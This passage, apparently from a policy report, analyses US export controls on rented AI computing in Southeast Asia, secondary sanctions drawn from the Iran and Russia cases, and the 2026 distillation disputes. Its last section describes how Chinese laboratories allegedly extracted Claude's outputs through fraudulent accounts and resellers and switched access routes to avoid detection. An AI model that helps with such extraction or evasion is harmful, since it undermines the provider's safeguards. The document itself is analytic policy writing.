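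The news-summary site AiSeek's *US blacklists Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies* (2026) dates the Commerce Department's investigation of Megaspeed to 2024. Investigators asked Nvidia for records in May 2025, and in June 2025 American and Singaporean officials inspected the company and interviewed Alice Huang. BIS put Megaspeed on the Entity List 17 months after the inspection.

It did so on 23 November 2026, four days after the new rule took effect, and named seven companies:

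| Where BIS listed it | Company |
| --- | --- |
| Singapore | Megaspeed International, Swiftdata, Apex Enterprise Solutions |
| Malaysia | Speedmatrix, MSFusion, PT Megaspeed International |
| Thailand | Megaspeed (Thailand) |

All seven face a presumption of denial. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that the notice cites a "significant risk" of diversion but does not state that any took place. The standard for listing allows this, but the listing therefore adds no evidence for the allegations.

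The additions appear to have ended the long pause in new listings that CSIS described. They also show a drawback of suspending the affiliates rule, because BIS had to find and name each subsidiary. It listed PT Megaspeed International under Malaysia, but Malaysia's trade ministry said the company did not exist there. According to Tan, it is Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary.

### Malaysia and Singapore respond

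In June 2025, after the report about the engineers and their suitcases, Malaysia's trade ministry said the country did not take sides over unilateral sanctions. It also reminded companies to comply with other countries' export controls when doing business abroad, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysian data centres not impacted by Nvidia chip uproar* (2025). The ministry noted that Malaysia did not then class servers with Nvidia chips as controlled goods. The following month it issued a directive requiring a permit to export, tranship or transit American AI chips, as TechNode Global reported. The permit helped against smuggling but not renting, because a rented chip never leaves Malaysia.

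By November 2026 the ministry was helping to carry out an American rule. Two days after BIS released it, the government said that data centres had to comply (CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026)). On 24 November the ministry said its investment agency would notify all data centre operators in the country of the listings and advise them not to host the seven companies, lease them space or provide them with services.

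The agency's advice goes further than the Entity List, which restricts what suppliers may send a company but does not generally forbid renting it floor space. The advice is not legally binding, but few operators are likely to ignore it.

Malaysia has a lot of investment to lose. It has attracted nearly $100 billion of data centre investment since 2021. In the first nine months of 2026, data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2 per cent of all the investment it approved, according to *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa 2026). The United States was the largest foreign investor across the economy, with about 60 billion ringgit, compared with about 38 billion each from China and Singapore. Data centres also need American chips, so the threat of further licence requirements puts future investment at risk. These stakes may help explain why the government did not keep to its 2025 position.

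Singapore has relied more on its own criminal law. Its ministers have said that the country is not legally required to enforce other states' unilateral export controls but will not tolerate companies that use Singapore to evade them through deception. In February 2025, prosecutors there charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had misled server suppliers about where the goods would end up. Fraud requires deception, so the charge would not work against a Singapore company that openly rented chips to a Chinese customer. Singaporean and American investigations of Megaspeed continued after the listing, according to *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026).

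### The effect on the region's operators

Malaysia has approved 117 data centres, of which 55 are running. The damage so far seems to fall mainly on planned projects. Samuel Tan, who heads a Malaysian property consultancy, told Mustaffa that money had not left Johor but that projects that depend on Chinese customers could have trouble raising funds. Some operators had reserved electricity years ahead and set aside half of it for Chinese clients. Within days of the rule, one anonymous source in Shanghai, who used to manage a Malaysian project, estimated that up to half of the future capacity signed for in South-East Asia "may not happen".

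The rental price of a B300 fell 7 per cent, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November, according to an index cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The newspaper also reported that Asian data centres were sounding out American customers to replace Chinese ones. The fall could reflect a loss of Chinese demand, but technology shares also dropped sharply that month, and four weeks of data from one index are not enough to separate the two possible causes.

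Operators will obey more willingly if they can find other customers. A data centre that rents out 2,000 B300s all year at $7.19 an hour takes in about $126 million. If an American customer will pay 10 per cent less for the same chips, turning away a Chinese customer costs about $13 million a year, and an operator that wants Nvidia's next generation of chips will accept that. If nobody else wants the chips, the cost is the whole $126 million, and the operator will be much more tempted to accept a customer that is vague about who owns it. Demand for computing power was strong in 2026, which helps BIS, but a slump in AI spending would make the rule harder to enforce.

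### What Moonshot expects to lose

Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, normally leaves about six months between major releases. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that the company expects this gap to grow to twelve months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Z.AI's next flagship model, which was already late, may also be delayed further.

Moonshot's forecast is the most direct evidence that controls on rented computing could slow a Chinese frontier developer. It also implies that much of Moonshot's computing power is outside China, which is consistent with the White House accusation that the company used Nvidia's GB300 chips in Thailand. But the forecast is conditional and comes from unnamed people. Moonshot also has reasons to sound worried, because it may want help from Beijing, a licence from BIS or patience from investors.

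If a developer releases a model every six months, its newest model is on average three months old. With a release every twelve months, the average is six months. A delay of that size would therefore leave Moonshot's newest model about three months further behind the American frontier than it is now, even if each model were just as competitive at launch. If each new model were also weaker at launch, the gap would grow further. Chinese models trailed by about seven months on Epoch AI's average, so three more months would be a substantial change for one company, though competitors with more chips at home might take its place.

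Moonshot has been looking for capacity in Europe. The end-use control applies there too, so a European operator needs a licence to provide more than 12,000,000 TPP. But no European country is among the five for which BIS requires a licence for every shipment, so an operator in Finland, for example, can still buy chips without applying to BIS. This makes a breach less likely to be discovered before the chips are in use. A large European cloud company has as much reason as TSMC to refuse, so Moonshot may find it easier to rent from small operators.

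### What the rule leaves open

A developer can rent less than the threshold from each of several operators. Ten unconnected data centres with 700 H100s each would supply 7,000 chips without any centre needing a licence under the end-use control. They would be of little use for one large training run, in which the chips have to exchange results constantly. Connecting the sites would probably make them count as linked data centres. But they could answer customers' queries, run experiments and generate training data, because those jobs divide easily. A Chinese developer could move such work abroad and keep its best chips at home for the main run.

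Chinese developers may be able to rent more computing power than the threshold suggests, depending on how the rules aggregate it. BIS describes the threshold as computing power for "an entity", while Morrison Foerster's summary refers to "companies". If the limit applied to each customer separately, one building could serve ten Chinese developers, each below the limit. The law firm advises companies to comment on how computing power is counted toward the threshold before the comment period closes on 19 January 2027.

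BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show people, because it does not think they pose the same threat. Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, use such systems on a huge scale and also train frontier models. The same chips can do both jobs, and an operator that rents out whole servers usually cannot see what its customer runs on them. Inspectors would have to examine the customer's software, or at least patterns of electricity use and network traffic, to tell the two uses apart.

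Finding the customer is hard. A group of chips at the threshold is easy to overlook, since 760 H100s in their servers draw about one megawatt, while Malaysia's approved data centres could together draw about 23,500 megawatts. Location checks cannot identify a chip's user, so BIS will mostly depend on operators to report honestly, and on rivals, staff and journalists to report operators that do not.

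The rule also appears to leave out data centres in the United States. If an American cloud company installs a chip in Virginia and rents it to a Chinese laboratory, nobody has exported the chip or transferred it within a foreign country. The 2009 opinion would still apply, and changing that would require the Remote Access Security Act. This gap may be small, because the US government can easily reach American cloud companies, and they have a lot to lose if it objects.

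Much depends on how many licences BIS grants. It could approve most applications from operators with Chinese customers, as it approved some H200 sales, or refuse nearly all of them. It has not published any decisions yet, and existing services can continue until February 2027 whatever it decides.

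## Secondary sanctions: reaching a company through its banks and partners

Financial sanctions restrict who will do business with a Chinese developer at all, so they reach further than export controls on the chips it can buy or rent. They can apply to a loan or subscription that involves no chips, or to a rental of ten chips, which is far too small to fall under the November 2026 rule on data centres.

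The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers most American financial sanctions. Its blocking sanctions alone do little to a laboratory with no American property and few American partners, but secondary sanctions could hurt such a laboratory much more.

### How a bank comes to drop a customer

A foreign bank that makes payments in dollars usually keeps an account, called a correspondent account, at a bank in the United States. If a laboratory in Beijing owes $10 million to a data centre in Johor, the laboratory's bank tells its correspondent in New York to take the money from its account and pass it to the correspondent of the data centre's Malaysian bank. The payment goes through New York even though both companies are in Asia. A bank that loses its correspondent accounts can no longer easily make dollar payments for any of its customers.

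If OFAC wanted to cut off the laboratory, events would run roughly like this:

1. OFAC adds the laboratory to its list of blocked parties. American banks must freeze any of its money they hold.
2. OFAC warns foreign banks that handling significant transactions for the laboratory could cost them their correspondent accounts. It needs an executive order or an act of Congress that gives it this power.
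3. The laboratory's bank weighs the fees from one customer against its whole dollar business, and closes the account.
4. Suppliers and investors pull back too, because their own banks start asking about the payments and because OFAC may be able to block them as well.

No judge has to approve any of this. The laboratory can sue OFAC in an American court afterwards, but courts usually defer to the government on national security.

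Even a threat that is unlikely to be carried out can work. Suppose a bank earns $200,000 a year from the laboratory and $500 million a year from its dollar business (both figures are invented). A 1 in 2,500 chance each year of losing the dollar business is enough to cancel the profit from the laboratory.

### BNP Paribas and the rule it broke

The best-known sanctions penalty worked differently, because BNP Paribas, a French bank, had itself broken American law by moving forbidden payments through the United States. According to the Justice Department's *BNP Paribas Agrees to Plead Guilty and to Pay $8.9 Billion*, between 2004 and 2012 the bank processed more than $8.8 billion for Sudanese, Iranian and Cuban clients under US sanctions, most of it for the Sudanese clients. The bank removed clients' names from payment messages and routed payments through other banks to hide where they came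 from. In 2014 it agreed to pay $8.97 billion, and New York's financial regulator suspended its dollar clearing for a year in the business lines involved.

BNP Paribas's penalty was about as large as the payments themselves. If the bank had earned 1 per cent on them, its profit would have been $88 million, and a 1 per cent chance of such a penalty would have been enough to cancel it. An equipment maker with a 40 per cent margin would be deterred only by at least a 20 per cent chance of the maximum export fine, as calculated earlier. Banks handle large sums for small fees, so penalties based on the size of the payments deter them more easily.

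BNP Paribas could have avoided most of this liability by paying its clients in euros through Paris. Avoiding dollars would not protect a bank from secondary sanctions, because OFAC can punish a Chinese bank for paying an Iranian company in yuan even if the payment never passes through an American bank and breaks no American law.

### Iran's oil

Iran has been the longest test of secondary sanctions. It publishes no full figures for its oil exports, so the table combines estimates from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) up to 2018, from USIP, an American peace research institute, for 2019, and from the ship-tracking company Kpler for 2025 and the summer of 2026. The May 2026 figure comes from Bloomberg's *Iran’s Oil Lifeline Faces ‘Biggest Test Yet’ as China Steps Back* (2026).

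| Period | Barrels a day | Circumstances |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2011 | 2.6 million | Before the main US and EU oil sanctions |
| 2014 | 1.4 million | US and EU sanctions in force |
| June 2018 | 2.7 million | A month after the US left the nuclear deal |
| September 2018 | 1.9 million | US oil sanctions announced but not yet in force |
| October to December 2019 | 300,000 to 500,000 | US sanctions in force, without the EU |
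| 2025, to China only | 1.38 million | Renewed US pressure |
| May 2026, to China only | 160,000 | US naval blockade and weak Chinese demand |
| July and August 2026, to China through Hormuz | 530,000 | US blockade again from 13 July |

From 2012 the Treasury could close the American accounts of foreign banks that handled payments for Iranian oil, though Congress exempted banks from countries that were cutting their purchases significantly. That year Iran's oil exports fell to their lowest level since 1986, and its oil revenue fell from $95 billion to $69 billion, according to EIA's *Sanctions reduced Iran's oil exports and revenues in 2012* (2013). But the European Union, one of Iran's biggest customers, had also stopped buying, so the US sanctions were not the only cause.

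The campaign that began in 2018 is better evidence of what one country can do, because European governments opposed it. According to the EIA, France and South Korea stopped importing Iranian oil in July, about four months before the sanctions took effect. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, reports that Iran's exports fell from 2.7 million barrels a day to well below 500,000. Foreign refiners and banks gave up a large, legal trade because they valued their American business more.

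Iran's oil exports then more than tripled in about three years. The Washington Institute attributes the recovery to looser American enforcement and Chinese demand for cheap oil. According to the energy research group EPRINC, China took 30 to 50 per cent of Iran's exports before 2018 and 75 to 95 per cent between 2023 and 2025. Most of the buyers are "teapots", small independent refineries that sell mainly inside China. An advocacy group quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Iran’s Petroleum Exports to China and U.S. Sanctions* describes them as "not exposed to the U.S. financial system". S&P Global (2026) found that sellers prefer payment in yuan or in UAE dirhams.

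President Trump revived the pressure on Iran when he returned to office in 2025, but Iran's oil sales to China fell only 7 per cent that year, Khatinoglu reported for the broadcaster Iran International. Evading the sanctions does cost Iran money, because it sells its oil at a discount that EPRINC puts at about $2 to $4 a barrel. At $3 a barrel and 2025 volumes, the discount comes to roughly $1.5 billion a year, which is less than 5 per cent of the oil's value at $65 a barrel.

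In March 2026, after the war with Iran pushed up oil prices, Washington lifted for 30 days its sanctions on Iranian oil already at sea. China's state-owned refineries, which had left this trade to small independent refineries known as teapots, immediately began competing for cargoes. The state-owned refineries are much larger and do business around the world, so the sanctions had probably kept them away. The teapots had kept buying despite the sanctions.

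Fortune (2026) reported that Washington then sanctioned a larger refinery in April, Hengli Petrochemical's in Dalian, which can process about 400,000 barrels a day. California Insider wrote that the Treasury had also warned two Chinese banks of possible secondary sanctions. It quoted the analyst Max Meizlish, who thinks Hengli may depend more on China's banks than earlier targets did. Bloomberg reported that the recent sanctions had made some buyers wary.

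The steepest fall came with the naval blockade, which also began in April. Chinese teapots were losing money and cutting output at the time, so the blockade does not explain the whole fall. Offers to Chinese buyers fell again after a deal to end the war broke down and the United States restored the blockade in July (Liu and Chen, 2026, *Iranian oil offers to Chinese buyers fall as US blockade bites*). Estimates for the year differ widely. S&P Global's Platts service counted 1.58 million barrels a day going to independent refineries from January to May, while Kpler's figures in The National's *US sanctions add pressure to China’s Iranian oil trade* (2026) imply only about 830,000 a day through the Strait of Hormuz for the first half of the year. By either estimate, a year of renewed financial pressure before the war reduced the trade much less than the blockade did.

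### Russia's chips and its bankers

Russia's experience is closer to the AI case because the goods are chips. The United States and its allies barred most chip exports to Russia after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, but chips kept arriving. The Japanese newspaper Nikkei found at least $740 million of chips labelled as American makers' products in Russian customs records for the rest of that year. About three quarters of the shipments came from Hong Kong or mainland China. The Kyiv School of Economics estimated that in the first ten months of 2023 Russia imported $8.8 billion of the goods its weapons makers most needed, only about 10 per cent less than before the restrictions.

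Economists at the Bank of Finland found that the prices China charged Russia for export-controlled products rose by 87 per cent between 2021 and 2024, while prices of similar products for other countries rose by 9 per cent. Import figures in dollars therefore overstate how much Russia received. For example, if the goods in the Ukrainian estimate had become 50 per cent more expensive, spending 10 per cent less would have bought 40 per cent fewer of them.

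On 22 December 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14114, which let OFAC sanction foreign banks that handled significant transactions for Russia's military-industrial base. Akin Gump's *New Executive Order Authorizes the Imposition of Secondary Sanctions* (2024) explains that a bank could be at risk even if it did not know what a payment was for. OFAC could close or restrict its American correspondent accounts, or block it entirely. In June 2024 OFAC widened the definition of the military-industrial base to include everyone it had blocked under its main Russia order, but exempted business such as food, medicine and energy (OFAC, 2024).

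Large banks in China and Turkey became much stricter about Russian payments within weeks of the December order. Turkish exports to Russia fell by about a third in the first quarter of 2024 compared with a year earlier. China's exports to Russia fell by about 16 per cent in March, but its total exports also fell that month, by 7.5 per cent, so bank caution was probably only part of the reason.

Russian importers then turned to small regional banks in China, to agents who charged a fee to send payments through third countries, and to the Shanghai branch of the Russian state bank VTB, which was already under American sanctions. Some companies offset debts against each other so that no money had to cross the border. The threat of secondary sanctions had made the trade slower and more expensive, but China's exports to Russia were still about $115 billion in 2024, 4 per cent more than the year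 before.

### Why the threat works on some banks and not others

The condition given earlier for when an intermediary complies, *p × F + L > G*, explains most of this record. For a large international bank, *L*, the value of the access it expects to lose, far exceeds the profit from any one customer. For a small bank in northern China that clears no dollar payments, *L* is close to zero. OFAC acknowledged the problem in its 2024 advice, where it described small and medium-sized banks in countries that trade heavily with Russia as a particularly high risk. One of its examples was a small bank with many microelectronics customers that settled its Russian trade in local currency.

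The threat of losing American accounts also stops deterring a bank once the United States carries it out. OFAC cut off China's Bank of Kunlun in 2012 for dealing with Iranian banks, but Kunlun went on handling Chinese payments to Iran for years. It had no American accounts left to lose, so it was well placed to take business that other banks refused. VTB's Shanghai branch played a similar role for Russia.

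Moving the trade out of the dollar weakens both kinds of sanction, though not equally. A payment in yuan through Chinese banks gives American authorities no territorial basis for a BNP-style fine, and no New York bank sees the names of the parties, so detection is also less likely. A secondary sanction can still apply, and a bank that makes the yuan payment but also finances exports in dollars has as much to lose as before. The trade becomes safe only once it moves to a bank with little dollar business, and there are usually enough of those to handle a modest volume of payments. Russia and China say they settle more than 90 per cent of their trade in yuan and roubles.

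### What a blocked laboratory would lose

Unlike Iran's oil industry, a Chinese AI laboratory earns a lot of its income at home and does not need to ship anything. It can buy most of what it needs inside China in yuan. The table shows how its main partners would likely respond if OFAC blocked it and threatened secondary sanctions.

| Partner | Dependence on the dollar or on American business | Likely response |
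| --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese customers and local governments | Little | Keep paying in yuan |
| Large Chinese banks | Heavy | Might close its accounts, unless Beijing forbade it |
| Small Chinese banks | Little | Take over the accounts |
| Huawei and other Chinese chip suppliers | Little, with many already under US restrictions | Keep supplying |
| State-backed Chinese investors | Little | Keep investing |
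| Foreign investors and international underwriters | Heavy | Refuse new money and sell what they can |
| Data centres abroad | Heavy, through Nvidia chips and dollar loans | Cancel contracts |
| Foreign subscribers | Moderate, through American card networks and app stores | Leave, or find another way to pay |

A blocking sanction would first affect money from abroad. Z.AI sold $4 billion of new shares in Hong Kong in July 2026, and a sanction before the sale would probably have kept international banks and funds out of it. A sanction after the sale would do less. Z.AI lost about $310 million in the first half of 2026, so the $4 billion would cover six years of losses at that rate, provided the company held it in yuan at Chinese banks. However, its planned computing clusters would use up the money much sooner. DeepSeek has been less exposed because it started with money from High-Flyer, its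 founder's Chinese hedge fund.

Sanctions could slow the training of new models by cutting off computing power abroad. Moonshot expects longer gaps between its major releases if it loses all its overseas capacity. The BIS rule on data centres already covers large contracts, but it leaves gaps that financial sanctions would close. A blocked laboratory could not rent from an American cloud company in Virginia, which the BIS rule appears to allow. Nor could it safely rent 700 H100s from each of ten operators in different countries, because the sanctions would apply to the service however few chips were involved. A Malaysian operator, for example, would risk losing its access to the dollar system for a small contract.

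The operator would still have to know who its customer was, and a laboratory that rents through a newly formed Singapore company can hide from an OFAC list as easily as from a BIS rule. Sanctions help a little because the Singapore company's bank also checks its owners and has its own dollar accounts to protect. Banks screen payments routinely and most data centres do not, so American officials get a better source of information than the data centre alone.

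Inside China, the sanction would have much less effect. A laboratory that lost its account at a big state bank could switch to a city bank, as importers trading with Russia did, and pay its staff and electricity bills from there. It would probably lose some foreign researchers and academic partners. Beijing could also order Chinese banks not to comply, as it has done with some other American sanctions.

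### American companies that build on its models

A blocking sanction applies first to Americans, and many American companies use Chinese models. TechRadar reports that many have turned to DeepSeek because it costs far less than leading American models, and expects them to object if the government adds DeepSeek to the Entity List. A blocking sanction would disrupt these companies more, because the Entity List restricts what Americans may supply to a company but does not stop them from buying its services.

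If OFAC sanctioned Moonshot, an American start-up that pays the company for each query to its Kimi K3 model would have to stop, though OFAC usually allows a few months for winding down existing business. A start-up that had downloaded the model and ran it on servers in Oregon, paying Moonshot nothing, might be able to continue. That would depend on how OFAC applied sanctions rules on software and published information to model weights that anyone can download. American cloud companies that offer Chinese models to their customers would face the same uncertainty, and many would probably remove the models before OFAC resolved it.

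After Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights in July 2026, the administration was reportedly considering an executive order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter warning against broad restrictions on open models, according to Lawfare. Some signatories have a financial interest as well as a principled one, because Chinese open-weight models increase demand for the chips and cloud services they sell.

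The national security lawyers and policy writers who favour sanctions acknowledge this drawback. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) proposes starting with the Entity List and imposing full blocking only if laboratories keep copying American models. As a middle step, the government would forbid American cloud companies to sell the laboratories computing power for training, and would block individual executives. This would close the gap for American data centres with much less harm to American users, who could keep using the models. The government would threaten foreign cloud operators only in the last step, and the operator in Johor would give up the business because of that threat.

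### Alibaba is a different kind of target

The companies most exposed to the dollar would also be the hardest for the United States to sanction. Alibaba, for example, trains the Qwen family of models, sells cloud computing in many countries and has shares listed in New York and Hong Kong. Its international commerce business, which includes AliExpress, brought in about 132 billion yuan of its 996 billion yuan in revenue in the year to March 2025. A blocking sanction would stop American shareholders from selling their shares, interrupt payments from millions of foreign shoppers and cut off merchants who sell through its sites. OFAC's 50 per cent rule would extend the sanction to Alibaba's majority-owned subsidiaries, including many that have nothing to do with AI.

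Washington has backed away from targets of this size before. In April 2018 OFAC blocked Rusal, a Russian company and one of the world's largest aluminium producers. Aluminium prices jumped, manufacturers in Europe and America complained, and OFAC repeatedly extended the deadline for winding down business with the company. It removed Rusal from the list in January 2019, after the sanctioned oligarch Oleg Deripaska reduced his stake. In January 2021 the Treasury stopped other departments from adding Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu to the list of companies whose securities Americans may not buy, even though that ban is much milder than blocking.

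Alibaba's exposure still gives Washington a way to put pressure on smaller laboratories. Alibaba bought about 36 per cent of Moonshot in its 2024 financial year. If OFAC blocked Moonshot, the 50 per cent rule would not extend the sanction to Alibaba, because Alibaba is Moonshot's shareholder, not its subsidiary. But Alibaba would have to decide whether to keep investing in Moonshot and renting it servers, which would put its New York listing and large foreign business at risk. Under the compliance condition it should walk away, since it could lose far more than Moonshot is likely to earn it. Beijing would press it to stay, however, and Alibaba has more to fear from Beijing than a foreign bank has. A European cloud company would face no such pressure to stay and would almost certainly drop Moonshot.

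### What Washington has tried against AI companies

OFAC does not appear to have blocked any frontier developer as of early December 2026. The nearest precedent came on 19 October, when it sanctioned Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, a start-up, and four entities that had backed it or were linked to its backer. Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, founded Zhisuan in 2023. Prosecutors showed that he had copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material on Google's AI systems and told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). A jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets in January 2026. A judge later dismissed the espionage counts and sentenced him to 12 months in prison, and the Justice Department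 is appealing, according to AP's *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex* (2026).

The other four entities are MiraclePlus, a Beijing programme that gives start-ups early funding, and three partnerships linked to it. The State Department said MiraclePlus had provided seed money in return for a stake in Zhisuan. The jury had judged Ding, not MiraclePlus, so Washington punished an investor without first proving a case against it in court. Other funds that back Chinese AI companies may now check more carefully where a founder's technology came from.

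The listing combines almost every financial measure the law offers. OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026) froze the partnerships' property, banned their dollar and foreign exchange transactions within American jurisdiction, limited loans from American banks and forbade Americans to make significant investments in them. Companies have until 19 January 2027 to wind down certain dealings, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Over Google Trade-Secret Theft* (2026). But OFAC lists two of the three partnerships as "RMB" funds, which means they invest in yuan, so they can probably keep investing in China with little trouble. China's commerce ministry called the sanctions egregious and promised "necessary measures" without naming any.

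Washington had used the same statute only once before, in February 2026. King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026) describes that case, which involved a Russian national and two companies, one of them in the United Arab Emirates. The statute requires significant theft of American trade secrets, and the Google documents easily met that requirement. Just Security considers the statute a poor basis for sanctions over distillation, because it is unsettled whether a model's answers are trade secrets, and prefers a new order under IEEPA.

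The leading laboratories have faced threats of sanctions. In July 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions on Chinese model makers were "on the table", as SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026) reported. A month earlier, the administration had held off on a milder step, adding DeepSeek to the Entity List. An interagency panel had approved adding it and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but officials wanted to avoid friction with Beijing, according to Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*. Beijing could also retaliate against sanctions. Just Security considers American AI laboratories the most obvious target, but they have little access to the Chinese market, so it regards export controls on critical minerals as the more consequential option. The United States has no meaningful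 capacity to separate heavy rare earths, one group of those minerals.

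## Distillation: copying a model through its answers

A developer that cannot buy or rent enough chips can still use distillation to learn from another developer's model. During 2026, American AI companies and the US government accused a series of Chinese developers of doing this on a huge scale, while China's government defended the technique as normal practice.

### From questions to a trained model

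Engineers call the stronger model the teacher and the model that learns from it the student. The work usually has four steps:

1. The developer picks an ability it wants, such as finding bugs in software, and writes thousands of tasks that call for it.
2. It sends the tasks to the teacher and saves the answers.
3. It discards the bad answers, for instance by running the code to see whether it works.
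4. It trains the student to predict the good answers one token at a time. (A token is a word or a piece of one.) Each wrong prediction leads to a small change in the student's parameters, until its answers resemble the teacher's.

Many strong models write out a long chain of reasoning before they reply. This reasoning is better training material than the answer alone because it shows how to reach the answer. American companies now hide most of it. The teacher can also help with reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts a task many times and the developer rewards the attempts that the teacher scores highest.

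Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a story carried by AsiaOne. In one paper, from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translated them with another OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 examples, in two languages, to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. A former Alibaba engineer said the method appealed to Chinese teams because they could reuse the result of one expensive query.

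Developers commonly distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run, and no law forbids the technique. The dispute is over distilling another company's model without permission. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its models' output to develop competing models, with some exceptions. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, does not allow such use without permission.

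### Why export rules fit it badly

For years, export rules did not cover renting computing power because the chips stayed where they were. Distillation falls outside the rules for a similar reason. When a laboratory in Beijing sends a question to Claude, the model stays on its server and the laboratory receives text. The November 2026 rule on data centres does not change this, because it is based on the number of chips rather than the number of questions.

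Chip controls also restrain suppliers that would otherwise want to make the sale, but Anthropic already wants to refuse. It does not offer Claude commercially in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, so a law against the sale would add little. Anthropic has trouble knowing when it is making such a sale, because Chinese laboratories reach its models through resellers that open accounts under false identities or use other people's credentials. Like the shell company in Texas, these resellers profit from each sale and have no legitimate American business to lose.

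Some of the traffic is easy to notice. Anthropic reported that Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly one per account every 100 seconds around the clock. But Anthropic also found that Moonshot had passed almost 300,000 requests to Claude over ten days through a network of 5,380 accounts. If the requests were spread evenly, each account sent fewer than six a day, about as many as an ordinary customer.

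The US government also used export controls for a time to curb foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models, according to a Financial Times report cited by Chen and Li (2026) in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. Their article appeared in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Such a restriction would keep honest foreign customers from using the models, but a foreign buyer posing as an American could still get access.

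### What 190 million exchanges would cost

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports how many exchanges with Claude the company attributed to each of five Chinese firms. An exchange is roughly one request and its reply.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million |
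| Z.AI | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 |

The exchanges total about 190 million, and Alibaba accounts for four fifths of them. The real number is probably higher, because three of the counts cover less than three weeks and Anthropic can count only what it detects. But the laboratories did not train on all of them. Z.AI used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected, and Alibaba also used Claude to help build its software for developing models.

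Anthropic did not publish the length of the exchanges or the price the laboratories paid. The estimates below assume $5 per million tokens sent to Claude and $25 per million tokens it generates.

| Assumed length of an exchange | Total tokens | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 tokens read, 500 written | 285 billion | $3.3 million |
| 4,000 read, 1,000 written | 950 billion | $8.6 million |
| 40,000 read, 2,000 written | 8 trillion | $47.5 million |

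The last row is realistic for programming, where the model may have to read many files before it changes one.

DeepSeek estimated that training V3 cost $5.6 million, at $2 for each of about 2.8 million chip-hours. At that rate, the frontier run described earlier, with 100,000 H100s working for 90 days, would cost $432 million. On the middle assumption, 190 million answers would cost more than V3's published training run but only 2 per cent as much as the frontier run. With the longest exchanges, they would cost 11 per cent as much as the frontier run. The laboratories may have paid far less, because some resellers use stolen payment cards and some laboratories share subscriptions among teams.

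Training on the answers also takes little computing power. One training pass takes about six operations per token for each parameter the model uses. For a student that uses 100 billion parameters at a time, a pass over 950 billion tokens takes about 6 × 10^23 operations, a five-hundredth of the frontier run. A cluster of 750 H100s, just below the threshold in the November 2026 rule on data centres, could do it in about three weeks. Anthropic has argued that chip controls limit distillation because large-scale extraction requires advanced chips. That holds for reinforcement learning, in which the student makes many attempts at each task, but much less for training directly on the answers.

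The developer still needs a capable model of its own before distilled answers can do much good. Moonshot first had to train the 2.8 trillion parameters of its Kimi K3 model on a vast amount of text. Distillation saves a developer research, failed experiments and the work of writing good examples, but it saves much less of the main training run.

### The accusations of 2026

On 12 February, OpenAI told the House of Representatives' committee on China that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories' work, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). OpenAI also said it had detected new methods of getting round its defences. Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to three Chinese companies: MiniMax (over 13 million exchanges), Moonshot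 (3.4 million) and DeepSeek (150,000).

Anthropic gave some of its reasons for naming these companies. Details attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and pointed to particular researchers at DeepSeek. The timing of MiniMax's traffic was consistent with its published product plans, and MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

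On 23 April, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology policy director, signed a memorandum, NSTM-4, accusing foreign entities based mainly in China of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains that the memorandum commits the administration to share information with AI companies and help them coordinate and develop good practice, but only to "explore" ways of holding the foreign companies accountable. The next day, the State Department reportedly told American diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

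In June Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting Claude's responses through 28.8 million exchanges over six weeks (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*). By September Anthropic's figure for Alibaba had grown to 151 million over a longer period.

On 22 July Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Fable, then a new Anthropic model, to build Kimi K3. He said the company had built an internal system that switched between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection. Johnson (2026), in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*, reports that Kratsios did not explain how the government knew this.

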